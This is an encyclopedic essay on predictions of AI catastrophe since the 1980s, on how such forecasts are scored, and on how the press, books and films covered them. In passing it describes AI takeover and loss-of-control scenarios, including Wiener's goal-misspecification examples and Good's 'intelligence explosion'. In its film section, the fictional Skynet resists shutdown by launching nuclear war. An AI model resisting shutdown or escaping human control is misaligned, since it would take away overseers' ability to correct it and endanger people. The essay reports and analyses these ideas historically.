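# Predictions of AI catastrophe in popular media since the 1980s, and how forecasts about transformative technologies have fared

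## What counts as a prediction, and how one is checked

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the branch of computing that tries to make machines do things that take intelligence in people. Some of its founders in the 1950s expected machines to match the human mind within a few decades, and other scientists worried about what would happen next. From the 1980s on, magazines, films, popular books and technologists told a mass audience that machine intelligence was about to transform human life or end it. Such claims are common again. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review for the American research organisation RAND, lists leaders of the top AI laboratories among those who expect "artificial general intelligence" within one to four years.

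That phrase is a loose label for human-level AI, meaning AI that can do nearly all intellectual work at least as well as people. Survey researchers ask about a close variant, "high-level machine intelligence". Superintelligence means AI far better than the best humans at nearly every intellectual task. An intelligence explosion is a rapid rise in AI ability once AI does the work of improving AI. An arrival-date prediction is a statement of when human-level AI will exist.

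### Forecasts, warnings, scenarios and stories

People use the word "prediction" for several different things, and most of them don't allow a clean verdict.

A forecast counts as a prediction. It is a statement about the future, with a date, a probability or both, that is definite enough for someone to later find it right or wrong. An invented example is "There is a 30 per cent chance that by the end of 2030 an AI system will have passed every exam in a medical degree."

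A warning is a statement that something bad may happen, often with no date, and often meant to prevent it. An example is "If hospitals let AI systems set drug doses without a doctor's check, one software error could kill thousands." If hospitals keep the doctor's check and nobody dies, the warning may still have been sound, and it would be a mistake to count it as a failed forecast. But someone who never commits to a date can't be shown to be wrong, so they shouldn't get much credit when something bad eventually happens.

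A scenario is a detailed story of how events might unfold, offered as one plausible path. Say a laboratory automates its own research in 2028, its systems design a new chip in 2029, the army buys the systems in 2030, and by 2031 no general understands the orders they issue. The detail makes the story vivid but also less likely. If each of the four steps has an 80 per cent chance given the steps before it, the chance of all four happening is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 41 per cent. Scenarios can still be useful. Sarma and colleagues compare them to defence planning, where staff prepare for plausible and grave contingencies without first agreeing on how probable they are.

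Fiction does not count as a prediction. A novelist who writes about a lighthouse computer luring ships onto the rocks is telling a story and does not have to say when it will happen.

In practice, people confuse warnings, scenarios and forecasts. A journalist who adds a year to someone's warning turns it into a forecast, and a reader can easily mistake a scenario with dates for its writer's best guess.

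### When, what, and what follows

A typical dramatic prediction, also invented, is "By 2035 superintelligent machines will have taken every job." It makes claims about timing, capability (what the machines will be able to do) and consequences for people. Each can fail on its own. If the machines arrived in 2050, the date would be wrong, but the other two claims could still be right. Or the machines might arrive on schedule and most people might keep working anyway, because of law, cost or a preference for dealing with humans.

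Sarma and colleagues divide the path to consequences more finely. They separate the moment when a capability first exists, probably inside the company that built it, from its deployment in widely used products, and both of these from the point where it measurably shifts productivity, jobs or security. On their account a computer scientist who forecasts general AI by 2030 and an economist who forecasts no major effect on jobs until 2045 could both be right. When American factories electrified, productivity gains across the sector came two to four decades after the first adoption. ChatGPT, on the other hand, reached 100 million users within two months of its launch, so the old gaps may be a poor guide to AI. (A big user count is still only deployment.)

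### Resolution and scoring

Resolution is the decision, under stated criteria, on whether a forecast event happened. Most of the work is in writing the criteria. The forecast "AI will reach human level" is hard to judge because it doesn't specify the tasks, the people used for comparison, or who runs the test. Public forecasting sites such as Metaculus, which pool probability estimates from many volunteers, have to replace the phrase with concrete tests. Sarma and colleagues point out that these tests are narrower than the broad idea, so machines can pass them sooner, and the dates on such sites are probably earlier than those given by experts who have the broad idea in mind.

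A forecast misses its deadline if the predicted date passes without the event. A forecast for 2040 is still open, however plausible or implausible it seems today. A claim that machines will "soon rival the mind" is too vague to check, because no outcome would settle it. A list of failed predictions that combines all three kinds will overstate the failures. Even a missed deadline shows only that the date was wrong, because the event may still happen decades later.

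Probabilities need something more, since a forecaster who gives an event 70 per cent has also allowed a 30 per cent chance that it won't happen. Calibration is the match between stated probabilities and how often such events happen: of all the events to which a well-calibrated forecaster gives 70 per cent, about seven in ten occur. The usual way to put a number on accuracy is the Brier score. Write the probability as a number *p* between 0 and 1 and the outcome *o* as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Square the difference, then average over all *N* forecasts:

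Brier score = (1/*N*) × Σ (*p* − *o*)²

Lower is better. Zero is perfect, 1 is the worst possible, and anyone who answers 50 per cent to everything gets exactly 0.25. Here are two invented forecasters, Ana and Ben, on three invented events, each with a deadline at the end of the same year:

| Event | Outcome | Ana's *p* | Ana's squared error | Ben's *p* | Ben's squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
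| A driverless taxi service opens in Lisbon | 1 | 0.9 | 0.01 | 0.7 | 0.09 |
| An AI system passes a national bar exam | 1 | 0.9 | 0.01 | 0.6 | 0.16 |
| A robot runs a hotel kitchen alone for a month | 0 | 0.9 | 0.81 | 0.3 | 0.09 |
| **Brier score (average)** | | | **0.277** | | **0.113** |

Ana was right about two events out of three but still did worse than someone who says 50 per cent every time, because one confident miss brought a penalty of 0.81. Ben was never very confident and scored much better than Ana. The score penalises people who expect too little just as heavily. Giving 5 per cent to something that then happens brings a penalty of about 0.90.

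Three events are far too few to judge anyone's calibration. The problem is worse for human-level AI, because nobody has a track record of correctly predicting when it will arrive. Sarma and colleagues say Metaculus is well calibrated on its resolved questions, but they doubt that skill on short, well-specified questions carries over to an unprecedented event.

One alternative is to start from history. A forecaster chooses a reference class, which is a group of past cases to compare with the new one, and finds the base rate, which is how often something happened within that class. If 2 out of 40 past scares about new machines had ended in disaster (invented figures again), the base rate would be 5 per cent. People disagree about which class to use for AI, since past technology scares give a quite different starting point from past meetings between a more capable species and a less capable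 one.

### Predictions before 1980

Fear that machines will overtake people predates the computer. In *Darwin Among the Machines*, a letter to The Press of Christchurch, New Zealand, dated 13 June 1863, the English writer Samuel Butler argued that machines were evolving much as animals do, with usefulness to people replacing natural selection, and that humans were building their own successors. People would end up like today's horses and dogs, kept and mostly treated kindly. Butler called the outcome "simply a question of time" and proposed destroying every machine immediately, though it is hard to tell how far he was joking. He gave no date beyond "the course of ages", so his prediction cannot be checked. According to Osborne's *In New Zealand, the young Samuel Butler suggests the Darwinian rise*, the piece later went into Butler's novel *Erewhon* (1872).

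The computing pioneer Alan Turing also gave no date for his prediction. In a 1951 passage that Muehlhauser (2012) quotes in *AI Risk & Opportunity*, he wrote that thinking machines would soon "outstrip our feeble powers" and that people should at some stage expect them to take control.

In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960), Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics (the study of control and communication in animals and machines), described a mechanism by which machines could cause harm. Programs that learned checkers (draughts) from their own games could, after ten to twenty hours of play and training, beat the person who had programmed them, using tactics that person had not foreseen. Because machines can act in unforeseen ways and faster than people, an operator may understand what a machine is doing only after it has finished, when it is too late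 to step in. Wiener wrote that people had therefore better be sure in advance that "the purpose put into the machine is the purpose which we really desire". His examples were a bottle factory, set to maximise output, that ruins its owner with unsaleable bottles, and a machine trained on war games that wins on points at the cost of the country.

Wiener put no date on any of this. He declined even to guess when machines would play master-level chess, though friends working on the problem told him ten to 25 years. Freethink's *AI doomerism isn't new. Meet the original alarmist*, a reprint from a project that collects old panics about technology, nonetheless lists his prophecies among those that didn't come true. That seems wrong for the 1960 article, which is a conditional warning with no deadline. The Freethink piece also quotes a better objection from the time, by Arthur Samuel of IBM, who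 replied that a machine has no will and that nothing comes out of it that people haven't put in. But the bottle factory does its damage without a will, by carrying out exactly what its owner put in.

Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, two of the founders of AI research, made four predictions with a ten-year deadline. They gave them in a talk to operations researchers in Pittsburgh on 14 November 1957, published as Simon and Newell (1958), *Heuristic Problem Solving*. They predicted that a computer would be world chess champion, unless the rules barred it; that one would discover and prove an important new theorem; that one would write music that critics accepted as having considerable aesthetic value; and that most theories in psychology would take the form of computer programs, or of qualitative statements about them. They were extrapolating from real but small successes: a program that found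 proofs in elementary mathematics, one that played decent checkers, and a computer in Illinois that composed counterpoint.

The chess prediction is the easy one to score. Its deadline was late 1967, and IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov in 1997, as Conversable Economist recalls in *1957 when machines that think learn and create arrived* (2020), so the capability arrived thirty years late. Muehlhauser (2016), who traced many early AI predictions back to their original texts for the Open Philanthropy Project, an American funder, quotes a history in which the first researchers believed that whoever got to the essence of great chess would have reached the core of human intellect. Deep Blue did not meet that larger expectation, because it could only play chess.

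The predictions about the theorem and the music are harder to settle because they depend on words like "important" and "considerable," and nobody had named a judge. Simon never conceded that the predictions had failed. In a 1998 email exchange with the computer scientist William Rapaport, titled *citation needed for your prediction about chess*, he called the four predictions "a highly successful exercise in futurology" and said he would make them again, for the same reasons. The date he gave for chess, at least, is hard to reconcile with that claim of success.

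Simon is better known for a line from 1960, that within twenty years machines would be capable of "doing any work that a man can do". Quoted alone, it is a failed forecast of human-level AI by 1980. Muehlhauser found that the context complicates this reading, because Simon was applying the economists' doctrine of comparative advantage, under which work goes to whoever is *relatively* best at it, so people keep some jobs even if machines can do them all. Simon expected humans to keep work in rough physical surroundings, some kinds of open-ended problem solving, and face-to-face services. Muehlhauser concludes only that it "isn't so clear" Simon meant human-level AI, which seems about right, since the sentence still makes a very strong claim about capability. Simon's claim about the consequences for work did much better. The economist Richard Langlois, in *Cognitive Comparative Advantage and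 the Organization of Work* (2002), judged that the essay's picture of work in 1985 held up remarkably well, unlike Simon's better-known predictions about AI research.

I. J. Good, a British statistician who broke codes with Turing during the Second World War, went further than Simon and repeatedly offered dates. *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (Good, 1962) describes first building a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard. The next machine, for many times the money, would have that of a human baby, and one with that of the baby Newton would cost a little more. This last machine would be educated, taught how it is made, and asked to design a better and cheaper machine, after which science would advance explosively. Good guessed that "all this will come to pass" in 1978, at a cost of around $500 million, give or take a factor of ten, and added that his expectations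 might be wrong.

In 1965 Good gave the idea its lasting form, in a paper that was both hopeful and alarmed. An "ultraintelligent machine" would far surpass the cleverest person at every intellectual activity, including designing machines, so it would set off an intelligence explosion and be the last invention people need ever make. Barrat, in *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever invent*, notes that people who quote this usually leave out the paper's opening sentence, which says human survival depends on building such a machine early. They also usually leave out a condition at the end, that the machine be "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

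Muehlhauser lists four forecasts by I. J. Good. In 1959 Good guessed twenty years, multiplied or divided by one and a half, which gives a range from about 1972 to 1989. He next gave 1978, then in 1965 called the machine "more probable than not" within the twentieth century, and in 1970 gave about 1994, plus or minus ten years. All of these dates passed without such a machine. The 1965 forecast is the easiest to excuse, since "more probable than not" could mean as little as 55 or 60 per cent, and a miss at 60 per cent scores 0.36 on the Brier scale, which is poor but not terrible. The four misses don't count as four separate failures, because they were one man's successive guesses about a single event.

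Not everyone shared Simon and Good's views. Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, wrote in 1963 that machines taking over was "a long way in the future", if it happened at all. When the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky offered bets at a 1961 panel on what computers would eventually manage, John Pierce of Bell Labs asked, "Will I live so long?" Most early papers in the field gave no view on the pace of progress, and Muehlhauser suspects that doubters had less reason than enthusiasts to write one down. That would tilt the surviving quotations towards optimism. Doubtful quotations would add to the tilt, such as the promise that *Life* magazine attributed to Minsky in 1970 and that he denied making. In a 1972 survey, computer scientists' estimates ranged from under twenty years to more than fifty. By Muehlhauser's reading, few experts discussed human-level AI as a medium-term possibility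 after about 1973.

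## What magazines, newspapers and popular books said

### The *Life* quotation

On 20 November 1970 *Life* magazine published Brad Darrach's "Meet Shaky, the first electronic person", about an experimental robot in California. Darrach reported that Marvin Minsky had promised that "in from three to eight years" there would be a machine with "the general intelligence of an average human being". The machine would read Shakespeare, grease a car and play office politics. It would then teach itself, reach genius level in a few months, and soon afterwards have "incalculable" powers. Other researchers told Darrach that this was a little wishful, and many said it would take fifteen years.

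Read literally, that is a forecast of human-level AI and an intelligence explosion by about 1979, or by 1985 according to more careful colleagues, and neither happened. But Muehlhauser, who went through the histories and interviews, found that Minsky wrote a long rebuttal at the time and later called the quotation "made up". Bert Raphael, who worked on the robot, Shakey, and spent a lot of time with Darrach, said that the team never demonstrated anything during the visit and that many of the direct quotations were imaginary or completely out of context. Darrach also misspelled Shakey's name throughout, called Alan Turing "Ronald", and wrote that the robot could travel about the moon for months without instructions from Earth, when it could barely get down a straight corridor.

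Minsky's memory may have been wrong too. He recalled having believed in 1970 that an intelligent system would take between four and four hundred years, but the earliest record Muehlhauser could find of him endorsing that range dates from 1981. In 1967 he had written that "within a generation" the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be "substantially solved", which was also too optimistic. That sentence is better evidence than the one in *Life* that the founders of AI expected too much, because Minsky certainly wrote it.

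Quotations also change as people repeat them. In *Life*, Minsky said that if people were lucky, the machines "might decide to keep us as pets". Thirty years later, American Heritage (2001) reported that he had said, around 1967, that "within 10 years computers won't even keep us as pets". He may have said both, but only the second version includes a deadline, so it reads as a failed forecast rather than a grim joke.

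John McCarthy, another founder of the field, gave reporters much broader forecasts, which were hard to get wrong but also hard to write headlines about. Muehlhauser found a 1977 article in which McCarthy said that AI needed conceptual breakthroughs, "1.7 Einsteins and 0.3 of the Manhattan Project", and would take five to 500 years. A year later he gave the same range for household robots.

### Expert systems and the threat from Japan

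The excitement returned in the early 1980s with expert systems, programs that applied rules taken from human specialists to one narrow task. One, R1, configured customers' orders at the computer maker Digital Equipment Corporation, and by 1986 was saving it an estimated $40 million a year. The chemical company DuPont had 100 such systems in use and 500 in development. According to the textbook history that Muehlhauser quotes, the AI industry grew from a few million dollars in 1980 to billions in 1988.

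Journalists sometimes made these narrow programs sound grander than they were. *Fortune* opened a 1982 article by ranking a truly intelligent computer with the Industrial Revolution and asking whether researchers were "on the threshold of a breakthrough". Muehlhauser thinks the opening was only a hook, which seems right, because the rest of the article was about how hard it was to get even simple programs to work. Near the end, Patrick Winston, a leading AI researcher, worried that a fad would raise "romantic expectations" and lead to great disappointment, as had happened before. In a talk, Arthur Samuel (1983), who had answered Wiener in 1960, quoted a recent banner headline that AI was "no longer science theory" and confessed to "a profound feeling of personal inadequacy" in addressing the subject.

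The big popular scare of the decade was about Japan. In 1981 the Japanese government announced the Fifth Generation Computer Systems project, a ten-year, $500 million plan to develop new computers and AI software. The computer scientist Brian Gaines recalled in *Perspectives on Fifth Generation Computing* that the proposal was "a shock at first", but Western researchers quickly reoriented their work to match it.

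Edward Feigenbaum, the leading advocate of expert systems, and the writer Pamela McCorduck brought the alarm about Japan's national AI project to a general audience in *The Fifth Generation: Artificial Intelligence and Japan's Computer Challenge to the World* (1983). According to *Broken Promises & Empty Threats* (Garvey, 2018), a history of AI's booms, they argued that knowledge would soon matter more to a nation's wealth than raw materials. Japan had few raw materials, they reasoned, so it had to dominate computing and build a "knowledge industry". They concluded that its AI project must be an attempt to become "the dominant industrial power in the world". If it worked, they warned, the United States would end up as "the first great postindustrial agrarian society", so Americans needed a large national project of their own.

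The weakest step in the argument is inferring Japan's plans from its needs. As Garvey points out, the Japanese planners had built a post-war computing programme around basic research for the first time, with no commercial products in view. One of their main aims was to make computers easier to use in Japanese. Even if the government had wanted to dominate the world economy, announcing a research project was very weak evidence that the research would succeed.

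The wider press took up the same theme. The *Daily News* ran a two-part series in April 1983. The blogger rbielak, who kept the second part, now sums it up in *Blast from the past* as a prediction that Japanese expert systems "were going to take over the world", though the newspaper's headline was the milder "Japanese Computer Challenge". Creative Computing (1984), a computer magazine, said that success would give Japan leverage over all kinds of industries at home and abroad. These pieces describe a country taking over by building better computers, rather than machines pursuing goals of their own.

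Japan did not come to dominate the world economy through AI, and its own economy collapsed in the early 1990s. But the prediction was very effective at raising money. Within months of the book, 13 American corporations had formed a research consortium. The US Defense Department's research agency followed with the Strategic Computing Initiative, a billion-dollar programme planned to last a decade. Gwern, a pseudonymous American essayist, writes that its supporters used fear of the Japanese project to lobby Congress, though many people doubted that the project would achieve much. European governments committed $1.5 billion over five years to a programme called ESPRIT, and Britain set up another worth $500 million. Those three public programmes alone came to about six times the Japanese budget.

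Garvey builds a general account of AI's booms on this episode. In the 1950s and 1960s researchers won money with promises, such as Simon and Newell's ten-year predictions. The roboticist Hans Moravec remembered colleagues who felt they couldn't promise less in a new proposal than in the last one, "so they promised more". The results fell short, and by the late 1970s funders no longer believed the promises. Garvey thinks Feigenbaum then switched to a threat, reasoning that Americans who would not fund AI for its promise might fund it to stop Japan from getting there first.

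There is some evidence for this. In 1981 Feigenbaum gave a keynote speech in Tokyo praising the Japanese project and calling for international collaboration, then immediately toured American computer science departments at his own expense to raise the alarm. But a man who sincerely believed in expert systems and feared that his country would fall behind in them might have done the same. Garvey shows that the alarm served Feigenbaum's interests, which is a good reason to check it especially carefully but doesn't settle whether he believed it. The technology also wasn't quite as empty as Garvey's title suggests, because R1 was saving money.

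Joseph Weizenbaum, who wrote the early chatbot ELIZA, reviewed the book in 1983 and noticed that the supposedly new Japanese ambitions were nearly identical to those Simon and Newell had said were close to being achieved in 1958. Anyone who remembered the earlier claims could have made the same comparison without expertise in Japanese computing.

### The AI winter

In 1984 the same *Fortune* writer returned to the subject, calling expert systems "the biggest technology craze since genetic engineering" and reporting that quite a few computer scientists thought the enthusiasm was out of hand. According to the article, systems that routinely beat human experts would be rare and very specialised. Two ideas were "years and years away": a diagnostic program superior to any doctor, and a system that gathers information from many sources, analyses it and offers conclusions. That forecast gave no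 date, so it could hardly be proved wrong. Still, readers who took it to mean decades were better informed than those who believed the advertising, since it took about forty years for chatbots to do something close to the second task.

In the same year a panel of senior AI scientists named the coming slump an "AI winter", meaning a period of lost confidence and funding after inflated expectations. Drew McDermott, the moderator, described "deep unease" among researchers who had been in the field for more than about four years. He worried that excessive expectations would "eventually result in disaster", by which he meant a collapse of support for the field. He wanted researchers to discipline themselves and educate the public before that happened.

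The AI winter that McDermott predicted came anyway. Wikipedia's *AI winter* dates the collapse of the market for Lisp machines, specialised computers for running AI programs, to 1987. The Strategic Computing Initiative cancelled new spending on AI in 1988. By 1993 companies were resisting new expert systems and the upkeep they required, and in the 1990s the Japanese project gave up its original goals. McDermott set no date, so he deserves little credit for timing, but he named the cause and the effect three years ahead, which was better than most predictions of the period.

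Muehlhauser concluded that most of the 1980s excitement about AI concerned narrow commercial programs rather than machines as clever as people. The collection of forecasts he examined has only three predictions published between 1971 and 1992 of when such machines would arrive, two by Moravec and one by the AI scientist David Waltz. Both men extrapolated computer power until it matched an estimate of the brain's, and neither relied on expert systems. Three is a minimum, since other people had assembled the collection and Muehlhauser came across several forecasts that it lacked. The *Fortune* articles and the 1984 panel support his conclusion better than this count does.

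One magazine column from March 1988 has aged better than the Japan scare. In *AI: great expectations*, published in the trade magazine *Manufacturing Engineering*, the young MIT roboticist Rodney Brooks wrote that he thought researchers would have to unlock the processes behind intelligence "one by one", "causing flurries of great expectations, followed by more modest real successes". That describes the next twenty-five years or so fairly well. It fits the 2020s less well, because companies now train single models that can write, program and do mathematics, abilities that arrived more or less together.

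In February 1989 *Popular Science* ran Naomi Freundlich's "Brain-style computers", about the revival of machines loosely modelled on the brain and their prospects over the next two decades. The magazine revisited the article in *A forecast on artificial intelligence, from the 1980s and beyond*, part of an anniversary series on its hits and misses. The subject was a good choice, because today's chatbots run on brain-style computing, usually called neural networks. Expert systems, which had attracted most of the money, did not become the main line of AI development.

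### How often newspapers wrote about losing control

Fear of the machines themselves took up a small part of the *New York Times*'s AI coverage in the late 1980s, according to *Long-Term Trends in the Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence* (Fast and Horvitz, 2016). Fast and Horvitz collected every *Times* article from January 1986 to May 2016, more than three million in all, and pulled out the paragraphs that contained "artificial intelligence", "AI" or "robot", just over 8,000 in total. Three paid online workers rated each paragraph on a five-point scale from pessimistic to optimistic about the future of AI. They also ticked any that applied from a list of hopes and concerns, including the concern that humans lose control of powerful AI systems.

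Optimistic articles outnumbered pessimistic ones by two or three to one across the thirty years. Coverage fell after 1987, reached its lowest point in 1995 and rose steeply from late 2009. Complaints that AI was making too little progress peaked in 1988. Loss of control came up only 231 times, in fewer than 3% of paragraphs. That count may be too high, because Fast and Horvitz counted a concern if even one worker marked it, and when they checked this rule on another concern, military uses, about a fifth of the labels were wrong.

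Fear of losing control of AI appeared in more than three times as large a share of AI articles in the last years of the study as in the 1980s. In 2009, a reporter described computer scientists debating whether to limit research that might lead to "loss of human control". The subject keywords most closely tied to AI included "space weapons" and "ufo" in 1986–1989 and "doomsday" in 2010–2015.

Takeover claims were rare in the *Times* of the late 1980s and still a minor theme in 2016. The study can't support a broader conclusion, because it begins in 1986, after alarm about Japan had peaked, and because the *Times* is a poor guide to what appeared in tabloids, on television or in cheap paperbacks.

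### From Joy's essay to the extinction letters

The fear reached a large technical readership in April 2000, when *Wired* published Bill Joy's essay "Why the Future Doesn't Need Us". Joy had co-founded the computer company Sun Microsystems, so he was hard to dismiss as an enemy of technology. He was worried about robotics, genetic engineering and nanotechnology (engineering at the scale of molecules). Nuclear weapons need rare materials and large installations, but Joy argued that small groups might one day do comparable damage with knowledge alone, because robots, engineered organisms and tiny machines could all copy themselves. One of his examples was "grey goo", a swarm of runaway nanomachines. He thought that computing power might make an intelligent robot possible by 2030, and he wanted people to give up the most dangerous lines of research.

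The essay is mostly a warning. Its one rough date has not passed yet, so it can't be counted as a failed or a successful prediction. It also ran against the mood of the time. Less than a year later, *American Heritage* wrote that thinking computers had once been "right around the corner" and were now "far off".

The next wave of headlines came in 2014. *The Guardian* reported that Elon Musk, head of the carmaker Tesla and the rocket company SpaceX, considered AI "our biggest existential threat", meaning a threat to humanity's survival. In December the physicist Stephen Hawking told the BBC that full artificial intelligence "could spell the end of the human race". Neither gave a date. Both were famous for work outside AI, which probably helped the stories spread but did little to help readers judge them.

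In 2023 the warnings came from inside the field. In March the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit, published an open letter calling for laboratories to pause training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. In May the heads of leading AI companies and many researchers signed a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. *Time* put "The End of Humanity" on a cover in June. The signatories knew far more about AI than Musk or Hawking did in 2014, but neither text gave a date for the harm, so the warnings cannot be checked against one.

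### Coverage since ChatGPT

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI* (Ryazanov, Öhman and Björklund, 2024) compared the six months before the launch with the six months after it, using 5,846 articles from 18 of the most visited free news sites in English. The monthly average rose from 132 articles to 842. Software sorted the sentences that mentioned AI by the kind of situation they described, such as a warning or a risky situation. The share of articles with at least one danger-related sentence rose from 37.7 to 44.8 per cent. These sites therefore went from about 50 such articles a month to about 380, mostly because the total number of articles grew.

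The "danger" category is wide and includes deception, weapons and crime. Two people read 400 of the danger sentences and found that AI was the source of the danger in about a third of the earlier ones and about two thirds of the later ones. Particular abuses such as fraud account for much of that increase. Threats from AI with no specified harm roughly doubled to around 30 per cent of the sentences. Some of those were presumably about extinction, but the study did not count extinction separately.

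Critics of the press thought that catastrophe was crowding out everything else. Freethink's *Media has a blind spot when covering the AI panic* describes early 2023 coverage as a contest of extremes that the dystopian side was winning, and quotes Nick Diakopoulos, a communication researcher, on the "Hollywood-ification" of public understanding. Diakopoulos later co-wrote a study that makes the complaint look exaggerated. *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025) covers 42,853 English-language news articles about AI from 27 countries, published between January 2022 and October 2024. The researchers used a language model to pick out the articles that reported negative effects and to sort those effects by type. Of the 16,312 articles that qualified, 50.6 per cent reported harms to society, such as lost jobs and political deception, 32.9 per cent reported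 legal harms or violations of rights, and 7.24 per cent mentioned existential risks.

That is about 1,180 articles, or fewer than 3 per cent of the AI articles collected. The model put roughly one in seven of a test set into a plainly wrong category, so the second decimal place is meaningless, but correcting errors of that size would be very unlikely to make extinction the main topic. Right-leaning outlets gave existential risks somewhat more space than left-leaning ones, 9.1 per cent against 6.8.

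Studies of tone mostly agree that the press has not been especially gloomy about AI. *Landscape of Generative AI in Global News* (2024) cites an analysis by Garvey and Maskal in which most AI news from 1956 to 2018 was positive, and another by Nguyen and Hekman that found an increasingly critical tone in four outlets. *Disappointment or hype?* (Vicsek and colleagues, 2026) examined 208 articles in three leading American dailies from the year before generative AI took off. It found a cautious tone and more interest in current uses than in speculative futures, with warmer coverage when only developers or vendors were discussing their own tools. The Reuters Institute's *How news coverage, often uncritical, helps build up the AI hype* argues that much coverage follows the industry's lead. This can be true alongside the alarm of 2023, because the alarmed stories and the uncritical business stories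 were separate articles, often in the same newspaper.

Attention to risk has kept growing. *Are AI Risks Priced in the U.S. Stock Market?* (2026) finds that the share of *Wall Street Journal* articles concerned with AI risks of every kind, not just catastrophe, grew from 0.31 per cent in 2016 to 7.70 per cent in 2025, with the sharpest rise after 2022. In September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a researcher at the AI company Anthropic, resigned in a widely read post. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) describes an "online panic" as millions of people learned that AI researchers put the chance of catastrophe at 10 per cent, 20 per cent or sometimes far more.

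The press of the 1980s offered hardly any probabilities, so these numbers are a change, but they are still hard to check. Someone who gives catastrophe a 10 per cent chance expects it not to happen, so a decade without catastrophe would be only weak evidence against their forecast. If a headline leaves out the time limit, readers can't check the claim at all.

### What press archives miss

A search for "AI" misses earlier concern about machines and jobs, because people then called the subject "automation" or "cybernation". Fast and Horvitz also went through the short summaries of *Times* articles from 1956 to 1986 and found just 40 that mentioned AI, the first from 1977. The first worry about AI and jobs appeared in the early 1980s. But a US Labor Department bibliography, which Garvey cites, lists more than 800 publications from 1956 to 1963 on the effects of automation, and President Kennedy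 called technological unemployment the major domestic challenge of the 1960s.

The choice of outlets matters as much. Ryazanov and colleagues note that the *New York Times* is the main source in six of the most comprehensive earlier studies, but their own sample leaves out newspapers that charge for access. Allaham and colleagues could retrieve only about a quarter of the articles on their list, partly because of paywalls.

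Many articles can look like a consensus when they repeat the opinions of a few people, or even one. Ryazanov and colleagues cite research on thirty years of British and American coverage in which the ten most-cited AI scholars took up 70 per cent of the space given to such experts. Another study found that one journalist, Cade Metz, had written more than 200 of the 3,098 articles it examined.

Archives provide the weakest evidence about what readers believed. To compare news coverage with public opinion, Fast and Horvitz applied their loss-of-control measure to public Reddit posts from 2010 to 2015 and found a rise like the one in the *Times*. This is some evidence that concern rose in both the newspaper and at least one part of the public. Reddit did not exist in the 1980s, so the same comparison can't be made for that decade.

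## Films and novels about hostile machines

The *New York Times* rarely discussed the idea of machines escaping human control in the late 1980s, but two popular films had already depicted it. *WarGames* opened in June 1983 and took about $125 million worldwide. *The Terminator* followed in October 1984, and its 1991 sequel took more than $500 million. Far more people saw these films and *The Matrix* (1999) than read Norbert Wiener or I. J. Good.

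### What the films show

In *WarGames*, a surprise drill reveals that many American missile officers won't turn their launch keys. Engineers at NORAD, the command that watches for attacks on North America, give the job to a computer that plays war simulations round the clock and learns from them. A teenager looking for video games dials into it by phone and picks "Global Thermonuclear War". The computer can't tell the game from real war, so it shows the generals a false Soviet attack and then starts working out the launch codes to win. It stops only after playing noughts and crosses against itself and learning that some games have no winner. Like Wiener's war-game machine, it has no ill will towards anyone. The story is set when the film was made and gives no year for a disaster.

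Skynet, the computer network that runs American nuclear defence in *The Terminator*, decides that all humans are a threat and starts a nuclear war. In 2029, when the survivors are winning, it sends a robot assassin back to 1984 to kill their leader's mother before he is born. The first film leaves the date of the war vague, but in *Terminator 2: Judgment Day* Skynet goes online on 4 August 1997 and becomes self-aware at 2:14 a.m. Eastern time on 29 August. When its operators panic and try to switch it off, it fires missiles at Russia because the Russian counter-attack will kill its enemies in America, and three billion people die.

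In *The Matrix*, people create AI early in the twenty-first century, fight a war with it and lose. The humans blacken the sky to deprive the machines of solar power. The machines respond by growing people in pods as a source of energy, and occupy their minds with a simulation of 1999. One character puts the real year at around 2199. Using people for energy is the least plausible of the mechanisms, since a human body takes in more energy as food than it gives off as heat, and burning the food would yield more.

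### Whether a story can be right or wrong

*Terminator 2* doesn't belong on a list of failed predictions, although the nuclear war it set on 29 August 1997 didn't happen. Good offered 1978 as his actual guess, whereas James Cameron, the film's director and co-writer, needed a date close enough to frighten an audience in 1991. Cameron also never gave a probability, so his date can't be given a Brier score. Even within the film the date isn't fixed, because the heroes try to prevent the war by destroying the research behind Skynet. The 2003 sequel moved the war to 2004 because its producers needed another war, not because anyone had revised a forecast.

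Ben Bova, executive editor of the science magazine *Omni*, claimed in May 1981 that science fiction presents "dimensions of the future that cannot be seen in any other way". The Awl's *The Future According to 1981* revisits that issue, which included William Gibson's short story "Johnny Mnemonic". Gibson's narrator observes that nobody can live without leaving behind "traces, bits, seemingly meaningless fragments of information". The Awl reasonably credits Gibson with getting this right, but the same story has drug-addicted dolphins with quantum detectors in their brains. Nobody set criteria in advance for judging the story as a forecast, so readers can count the details that came true and ignore the rest.

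People can check a specific claim taken from a story. The plot of *WarGames* requires that an outsider be able to reach a military computer by telephone. Whatever the writers intended, it was possible to check whether an outsider could do this in 1983, and President Reagan asked someone to find out.

### How *WarGames* reached the White House

Lawrence Lasker, who wrote *WarGames* with Walter Parkes, had known Ronald and Nancy Reagan since childhood, when they came to his parents' dinner parties. In MEL Magazine's *An Oral History of How the Movie ‘WarGames’ Inspired Ronald Reagan’s Cybersecurity*, he recalls that he rang Mrs Reagan's office and arranged a screening at Camp David. The President watched the film on 4 June 1983, the day after it opened.

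Four days later, Reagan attended a White House meeting about nuclear missiles and arms talks with cabinet members and sixteen members of Congress. According to Kaplan's history of cyber war, *Dark Territory*, Reagan put down his index cards and retold the film's plot at length while some legislators suppressed smiles. He then asked General John Vessey, the country's top military officer, "Could something like this really happen?" Vessey came back a week later and told him, "the problem is much worse than you think".

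Vessey could answer Reagan's question quickly because specialists already knew about the risk. In 1967 Willis Ware, a computer scientist at RAND, had warned that anyone who broke into one part of a shared computer network could get into the rest. The chief scientist of ARPANET, the forerunner of the internet, begged not to have to deal with security yet. Years later Lasker and Parkes, writing the film that prompted Reagan's question, asked Ware whether their plot was plausible. He told them that NORAD's computer was officially closed to outsiders, but that some officers left a port open so they could work from home at weekends.

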